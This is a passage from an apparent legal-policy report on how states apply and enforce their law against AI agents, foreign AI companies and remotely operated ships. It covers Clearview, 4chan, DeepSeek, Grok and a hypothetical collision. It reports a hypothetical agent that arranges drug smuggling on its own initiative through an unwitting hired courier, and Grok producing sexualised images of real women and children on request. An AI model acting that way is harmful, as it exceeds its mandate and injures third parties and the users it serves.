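Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could use location data, information about the user and any contract that names a governing law to choose which law applies. Developers could give it up-to-date databases of national law and put rules on jurisdiction in its standing instructions. Someone would also have to test how often it chose correctly. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) adds that a system must distinguish which court can hear a case from which law governs it. An agent that confused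 the two might apply only Dutch law to a dispute because a Dutch court could hear it.

The choice of country rarely matters for serious wrongs. Theft, fraud and extortion are crimes almost everywhere, and California's and New York's laws on frontier AI refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An agent can avoid these without determining where it is. The choice matters for acts that are legal in one country and illegal in another, such as online gambling, copying web pages for analysis or insulting a head of state.

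A good default would be for an agent to follow the law of its user's country and of the places where it expects its actions to take effect, and to stop and ask a person when those laws conflict. This would work better than following the strictest law that could apply, which a cautious developer might prefer. Under the strictest-law rule, a Dutch journalist's agent might refuse to help with an article about a foreign king because that king's country forbids criticism of him. The rule also fails when two laws contradict each other, since an agent can't both hand over an email to an American court and keep it in Europe. Users should not be free to pick the law, because they could then name the most permissive country in their instructions.

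### Crimes arranged by an agent

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people to do physical work. One advertisement in February 2026 was for someone to meet an agent's user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could have something illegal delivered the same way, and the person hired might not know it was illegal.

Suppose an agent working for a man in Singapore hires a courier in Antwerp to take a parcel to Rotterdam. The parcel contains drugs, but the courier believes it holds machine parts. Belgium and the Netherlands can both claim territorial jurisdiction because the courier carries the drugs through both countries. The courier is the only part of the operation with a definite location, but is likely to be innocent.

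English law and many other legal systems treat someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime as having committed it himself. If the man in Singapore planned the delivery, a Dutch prosecutor could therefore argue that he committed part of the offence in Rotterdam without leaving home. His use of an AI agent makes little difference to that argument.

The case is much harder if the user only told the agent to earn some money and the agent arranged the smuggling on its own. The courier did not know about it, the user did not intend it, and in law software cannot have a guilty mind. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. Belgium and the Netherlands would have jurisdiction but could convict nobody, whichever connecting factor they used.

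Krook proposes closing the gap by changing criminal law. Users and the people they hire would be strictly liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge, and would commit a more serious offence if they knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards. Developers would be responsible for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves as impractical.

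Strict liability would work badly if only some countries adopted it. Extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both states, so if the Netherlands made careless users liable and Singapore did not, the Dutch authorities could charge the man but probably could not have him extradited. Convicting him under Dutch law would also be harsh if he had no reason to expect his agent to do anything in the Netherlands. A foreseeability test like the one in article 5 of Rome II would be fairer, and it would give users a reason to limit the countries where their agents may act.

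## How a state enforces its law when the operator is abroad

A Dutch law that punished careless users of AI agents would have little effect on a man in Singapore whose agent sent drugs to Rotterdam, as long as he stayed in Singapore. Some lawyers and officials object that such a law burdens honest companies without affecting dishonest ones. Supporters reply that most companies obey without being forced to, and that a state with a valid claim can wait until the offender travels, opens an office or wants local customers.

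Enforcement depends largely on what the state can reach, which might be the machine, the person who ran it, the company behind it, or another firm that the company can't do without.

### Holding the machine

A ship is the best asset to seize, because it is usually worth more than the claim and its owner loses money every day it is idle. In a private claim, the claimant asks a judge at the port for an arrest order, an official delivers it to the ship, and the harbour authorities refuse to let the ship leave. The owner's insurer normally guarantees the claim in writing within days, and the ship is released. If nobody offers a guarantee, the court can eventually sell the ship and pay the creditors. Under a 1952 convention that binds the Netherlands, the claimant may arrest another ship with the same owner, so the fisherman's family does not have to wait for the one that hit his boat.

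Egypt used this power after the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021. An Egyptian court held the ship while the canal authority demanded $916 million, later reduced to $550 million. The owner was Japanese, the flag Panamanian and the crew Indian, but Egypt needed no help from those countries to hold the ship. It left on 7 July after a settlement for an undisclosed amount.

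The *Ever Given*'s crew had to wait on board for most of that time. Arresting a crewless ship avoids that hardship, but leaves nobody on board to watch for fire, pump out water or tend the mooring lines, so the court would have to put caretakers on the ship and add their wages to the cost of the arrest.

A port state can also detain a ship when nobody has a private claim against it. Inspectors check its certificates and, if they find clear grounds for doubt, examine it more closely and hold it until the owner repairs it. On an ordinary ship they also watch the crew at work, for instance in a fire drill. On a crewless ship they would have to test the link to the control centre. They could cut the connection at the quay and see whether the ship enters its planned fallback state, since IMO's MASS Code recommends that owners make this response testable. But the Code is voluntary, so to detain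 a ship that failed the test, inspectors would have to show that the failure also breached a binding rule, such as a condition of the exemption that let the ship sail without a crew.

Inspectors also have to keep a detained ship from leaving. The master of an ordinary ship is in the port and can go to prison for sailing. A control centre in another country could start the engines of an uncrewed ship remotely, so a careful harbour master would have an engineer disable them.

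Enforcement is harder at sea. Stępień and Rivera León argue that maritime enforcement has always assumed physical presence. Coastguards order a ship to stop, accept an inspection or change course, and the crew know they may go to jail if they ignore the order. In July 2025 the Colombian navy found a small semi-submersible boat with a satellite antenna and no crew to question. Smugglers had apparently been testing boats of this type.

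Boarding could also set off the ship's defences. Under chapter 12 of the MASS Code, a ship should be able to detect "physical intrusion by unauthorized personnel", and its systems might classify a coastguard team as intruders. If the ship loses its connection after a security incident, it should enter a fallback state, which might mean stopping in a shipping lane. The Code also recommends systems that let the ship coordinate with outside responders and keep them safe. Coastal states could build on this by requiring every centre to name a contact who answers coastguard calls at any hour.

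Stępień and Rivera León say that states need "remote enforcement mechanisms" for these ships, but they do not design one. The obvious candidate is an electronic stop order that would work on the ship without the centre's help. It would solve the coastguard's problem, but anyone who stole the code could halt a fleet, and a government could abuse it against ships that were passing lawfully. Requiring the centre to obey a verified order within minutes would carry less risk, and would fail only against operators already willing to break the law.

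Seizing a drone gives the state less leverage over its operator. Police can pick up one that has crashed or landed, but a small drone may cost less than the fine, and its operator can buy another. Large cargo drones are valuable enough to be worth holding. Shooting down a drone is legally risky, because article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States adopted the article in 1984, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. It makes no exception for aircraft with nobody on board, though it preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence.

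For software, seizure hardly works at all, because the parts dealer could restart its agent on another computer within minutes.

### Reaching the person

If the collision happened in Dutch waters, a Dutch prosecutor could issue a European arrest warrant for the operator in Antwerp. A Belgian judge would normally decide within 60 days, without involving a minister. Dutch law must allow a prison sentence of at least a year for the offence, as it does for causing death by negligence.

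Belgium may still refuse, because the EU's rules on these warrants let a member state decline if the offence took place partly on its own territory, and the operator was in Antwerp when she made her mistake. Belgium could then try her itself. It could also hand her over on condition that she serve any sentence in Belgium, since she lives there. Either way, one of the two countries can try her, which makes this one of the better cases for the Dutch prosecutor.

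Outside the EU, extradition is slower and less certain. The requesting state sends its case through diplomatic channels. A court usually checks that the act is a serious crime in both countries, and a minister often has the final decision. Some countries won't extradite anyone without a treaty.

Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Germany's constitution forbids it except to EU states and international courts. When American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, in 2018 over the company's emissions fraud, he stayed in Germany. States that refuse are often expected to prosecute the person at home, and German prosecutors did charge Winterkorn. His trial began in September 2024, but the court soon suspended it because of his health.

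FBI agents arrested a less senior Volkswagen manager, Oliver Schmidt, at Miami airport in January 2017 during a holiday trip, and that December an American judge sentenced him to seven years in prison. A state can make such an arrest more likely by asking Interpol for a red notice, a request to police worldwide to find a suspect and hold her provisionally. Each country decides whether to act on the notice. An operator who flies home from Brussels to Manila could therefore be safe in both cities and still face arrest where she changes planes.

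An arrest can change how a company behaves. French police detained Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Within a month, Telegram announced that it would give users' phone numbers and internet addresses to authorities that made valid legal requests. Durov could change the company's policy because he ran it. Arresting the operator from Antwerp would not have that effect, since the ship's manager could replace her the next day and leave the staffing as it was. Arresting people when they travel therefore deters executives who want to travel, but it can also make a junior employee bear all the blame for an accident when she had no say in how many ships she watched.

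### Making a foreign company answer

The EU's AI Act is meant to give authorities someone they can reach in the Union before anything goes wrong. Under article 22, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before making a high-risk system available there. Article 54 has a similar rule for providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open models. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, gives them to the authorities on request and answers their questions on the provider's behalf. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the authorities.

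A representative gives the authorities an address and a set of documents, but not the company's money or control over the system. Authorities can fine the representative of a high-risk provider for neglecting its own duties, but not for the provider's faults. In 2021 the English High Court reached a similar result under the GDPR, holding that people could not sue a company's representative over the company's breaches. If representatives were liable for providers' faults, few firms would take the work, and those that did would charge small providers a great deal.

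A provider that ignores the rule can be hard to punish. The Act partly addresses this by requiring importers in the EU to check that the provider has appointed a representative before they put its system on the market. The importer has an office and a bank account in the Union, so regulators can collect a fine from it. This does not help when customers deal directly with a foreign website.

Recognition of judgments, which lets a creditor use one country's court decision to collect in another, seldom covers fines. The American chief justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and most courts still follow that rule. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments covers civil and commercial cases but not administrative ones. Many American states have adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments that excludes fines and other penalties.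 Part of the reason is that a court collecting foreign fines would be using its own officers to carry out another government's policy.

EU members have made an exception among themselves under a 2005 decision, which lets one member state ask another to collect many kinds of fine, including some that administrative authorities impose. Belgium might therefore collect a Dutch fine on the Antwerp centre, but the decision would not help the Netherlands collect the same fine from the manager in Singapore.

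Even private claimants can lose this protection by suing in the wrong place. A Singapore court normally enforces a foreign money judgment only if the defendant was in the foreign country or took part in the case there. If the parts dealer ignored a Dutch lawsuit, the Rotterdam wholesaler might win 60,000 euros and be unable to collect it. The wholesaler would do better to sue in Singapore from the start, but it would lose some of the benefit of Dutch law. Singapore courts do not apply Rome II, and they normally ask whether the act was wrongful under both Singapore law and the law of the place where it happened.

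### Clearview AI and its unpaid fines

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Italy fined it 20 million euros in March 2022, and Greece and France fined it the same amount in July and October. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million in 2024 and said it was looking into whether the company's directors were personally liable.

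These fines come to almost 96 million euros. Clearview has no office in the EU, and it called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said that European authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. If prosecutors took up the case, the managers might have to avoid travelling to Europe.

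Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to change its practices, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The company appealed, and the First-tier Tribunal set aside both the fine and the order in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal accepted that the company's activities fell within the GDPR's territorial scope but held that the regulation did not cover their subject matter.

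On 7 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed the First-tier Tribunal's decision and held that the regulator did have jurisdiction. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal against First-tier Tribunal* notes that the lower tribunal must now hear Clearview's substantive objections. Clearview then obtained permission to appeal the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal. Even if Clearview loses there, the regulator will still have to win on the substance and then find assets it can collect from a company without a British office.

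Clearview did settle privacy claims in the United States, where it is based. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. The claimants had no better evidence than the European regulators, but the judge could have ordered the seizure of the company's assets.

The ICO had more success with Reddit, an American discussion site, which it fined £14.47 million for failing to protect children's data. Reddit appealed, then withdrew the appeal, and must now pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Reddit has staff in London, and its shareholders would not want a permanent dispute with a British regulator.

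### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom asked 4chan on 14 April 2025 for its assessment of the risks from illegal content on the site, got no answer and opened an investigation in June, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). On 27 August, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, asked a federal court in Washington to declare that Ofcom could not enforce the Online Safety Act against them, as Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability* (2025) reported.

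Ofcom imposed its first fine on 4chan, £20,000, in October 2025. In March 2026 it added £450,000 for the lack of age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for failures in the site's terms of service. It gave 4chan until 2 April to comply and threatened penalties of £800 a day after that, until 1 June at the latest. If 4chan did not comply during that period, the daily penalties would add about £48,000 to the £540,000 in fines.

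4chan has paid none of Ofcom's fine. Scottish Legal News reported that when Ofcom sent payment details, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. The American court that dismissed 4chan's suit did not decide whether the fine was enforceable, but it noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. Byrne reads this as a clear warning to Ofcom. He is campaigning for the GRANITE Act, a bill before both houses of Congress that would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them over orders like Ofcom's. If it passed, the British government could lose money in American courts for issuing such a fine.

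The Online Safety Act's wider record is better than 4chan's case suggests, but providers have paid little of what they were fined. In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom had issued eight fines to five providers, worth £2 million, and that one had been paid, according to Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026). By October providers had paid less than 2% of a much larger total. Most of the providers that owe money are foreign. Nine companies based abroad, or with no stated base, accounted for £6.1 million in fines by the end of June, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Ofcom refused to say how much it had received from them.

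Whether a foreign operator pays its fine is a poor measure of whether the law worked. Ofcom's chief executive told MPs that four of the fined sites had blocked British users and three were running unchanged, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (2026). A site that blocks British users has escaped the fine, but British children can no longer open it without disguising their location. Kiwi Farms blocked British users, and Ofcom suspended its inquiry, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void*. The pornography company AVS introduced age checks without paying its penalty, according to an Ofcom official's remarks reported by LBC. Ofcom (2026) announced in September that another pornography provider had introduced checks as it received a fine of £730,000.

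Byrne's own count weakens the sceptics' case. He has every reason to make the resistance look large, yet he says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. If he is even roughly right, a regulator that cannot seize anything in America got some kind of cooperation from nearly all the companies it approached. But the few that refuse may be the ones that most need regulating, so the count alone does not prove the sceptics wrong.

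Large companies with British offices have instead challenged Ofcom in British courts. Meta, X and TikTok objected to its demands for information, and a court dismissed their objections on 30 October 2026, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026).

### Blocking, app stores and payment firms

A state that cannot enforce its law against a foreign company can often act through the firms that connect the company to its customers. Internet providers can block a website, app stores can remove an app, and banks and card companies can stop payments. These firms have local offices and little interest in defending another company's service.

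In Britain, a court can order such firms to act against a site that keeps breaking the Online Safety Act. According to Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026), an unpaid fine is not enough for an order, and the site must still be in breach of its safety duties. Ofcom found in March that 4chan's breaches were continuing, so it could apply for a block. Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, says that the site has already allowed for a block and that the UK has a sovereign right to impose one. Both sides therefore agree that Britain may control what enters the country, but they dispute whether 4chan must help.

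Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. A state can also block the wrong service. In October 2024 Italy's automatic system for blocking pirated football cut many Italians off from Google Drive for several hours.

The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how app stores can add to a state's enforcement. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, though some people could still open the website.

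The authority's order could not stop people in Italy from downloading and running DeepSeek's published models, or from using them through another company that hosts them. But those users no longer send their conversations to China, which was the authority's main concern. DeepSeek, which had denied operating in Italy, also changed its attitude. In a separate case, Italy's competition authority investigated whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek gave binding commitments to improve the warnings.

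In January 2026, several states acted against Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the new year, users were asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within the week. Britain and the EU opened investigations, and California's attorney general sent xAI an order to stop.

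X first limited the image tool to paying customers. In mid-January it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block such requests in places where they are illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks later in January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that the company kept its promises. Reuters reporters who tested the tool that month found it still sometimes produced sexualised pictures of people who had not consented. X has an office in Paris, which French investigators searched on 3 February. They also summoned Musk to an interview.

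The blocks probably helped, since X made its largest change within days of them. But the company was also under pressure from California, which can enforce its orders at home, so it is hard to tell how much Indonesia and Malaysia would have achieved alone. The table lists these orders and their results.

| Company | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, in four EU states | About 96 million euros in fines and penalties | No known payment by October 2025 |
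| Clearview AI, in Britain | £7.5 million | Still in dispute more than four years later |
| Reddit, in Britain | £14.47 million | Reddit dropped its appeal and must pay |
| 4chan, in Britain | £540,000, age checks and a risk assessment | No payment and no compliance |
| DeepSeek, in Italy | A ban on processing Italians' data | App gone from Italian stores; published models still available |
| Grok, in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Temporary blocks | New limits on the image tool; blocks lifted in about three weeks or less |

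The companies that gave way had local staff or wanted local users. Clearview and 4chan had neither reason to cooperate. A state without a large market can use the same method only if other states act with it, as the three Asian countries did without planning to.

Shipowners also depend on insurers, classification societies and ports that will admit their ships, and a state can put pressure on any of them. A remotely operated ship also needs a satellite company to carry its signals. Ordering that company to cut the connection would be quick but dangerous, because it would leave a moving ship without its operator. A state should use that power only when the ship is at anchor.

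### Logs that may last thirty days

Even a state that holds the ship or the operator has to prove what happened. Under paragraph 9.10 of the MASS Code, operators should keep their logs for at least 30 days and give them to the flag state and "other marine investigation authorities" on request. The ship should also carry a voyage data recorder, the marine equivalent of an aircraft's black box, which the binding rules of SOLAS require on most large ships.

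Police and prosecutors are not on that list. Dutch accident investigators could ask the Antwerp centre for its logs, but their job is to prevent future accidents, and many countries restrict the use of their material in criminal trials. The paragraph also does not require the logs to be kept longer after an accident, so a company that deleted them on the thirty-first day could say that it had followed the Code. For data stored on board, the paragraph recommends means of protecting them during an incident and retrieving them afterwards, but it recommends nothing similar for data at the centre.

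Under the EU's European Investigation Order, a Dutch prosecutor can ask Belgium to collect evidence, and Belgium has 30 days to accept the request and another 90 to carry it out. If Belgium took the full time, the logs could be gone three months before anyone tried to collect them. The prosecutor can also request an urgent freeze under the same rules, and the Belgian authorities should decide on it within 24 hours where practicable. The prosecutor should send that request on the day of the collision and settle any other questions later.

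Panama cannot use the EU's procedure, but both it and Belgium have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. The convention lets one state ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, while the requesting state prepares a full request. Orders for emails under the CLOUD Act or the e-Evidence Regulation would not normally help, because they are aimed at communications and cloud companies. Uganda's investigators in the Entebbe crash had a harder task, because they needed recordings from a station in India and had no standing arrangement of this kind.

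The simplest fix would be a rule that freezes all logs automatically after any death, serious injury or major damage, until both the flag state and the coastal state release them. It would cost almost nothing, because storage is cheap and such accidents are rare. The IMO could add the rule to the binding code. Until then, a flag state can make it a condition of the centre's certificate.

### The invented collision, state by state

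Suppose the Panamanian ship hits the fishing boat 5 nautical miles off the Dutch coast and continues to Hamburg, its next port. Germany had no connection with the accident, but it now has the ship, the most valuable asset in the case. The fisherman's family can ask a German judge to arrest the ship, and German inspectors can detain it if they find it unsafe. The Netherlands has the strongest reason to act, but it has only the wreck, the witnesses and its own right to prosecute.

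| State | What it can seize | Whom it can reach | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The wrecked fishing boat; the cargo ship, if it returns | The boat's surviving crew, as witnesses | The operator and the logs from Belgium; data on board the ship from Germany |
| Belgium | The centre's equipment and logs | The operator and the centre's managers | The wreck and witness statements from the Netherlands |
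| Germany | The cargo ship and its voyage data recorder | Nobody involved in the accident | A claim from the family, a request from another state, or a fault found on board |
| Panama | Nothing abroad, though it can withdraw the ship's certificates | The owner, through the registration | Belgium's consent to inspect the centre; a port state to hold the ship |
| Singapore | The manager's files and bank accounts | The manager's directors and staff | The logs from Belgium |
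| Philippines | The operator's property there, if she has any | The operator, if she goes home | Evidence from Belgium and the Netherlands |
| United States | The software company's code, design records and assets | Its engineers and executives | The logs from Belgium; the ship's data from Germany |
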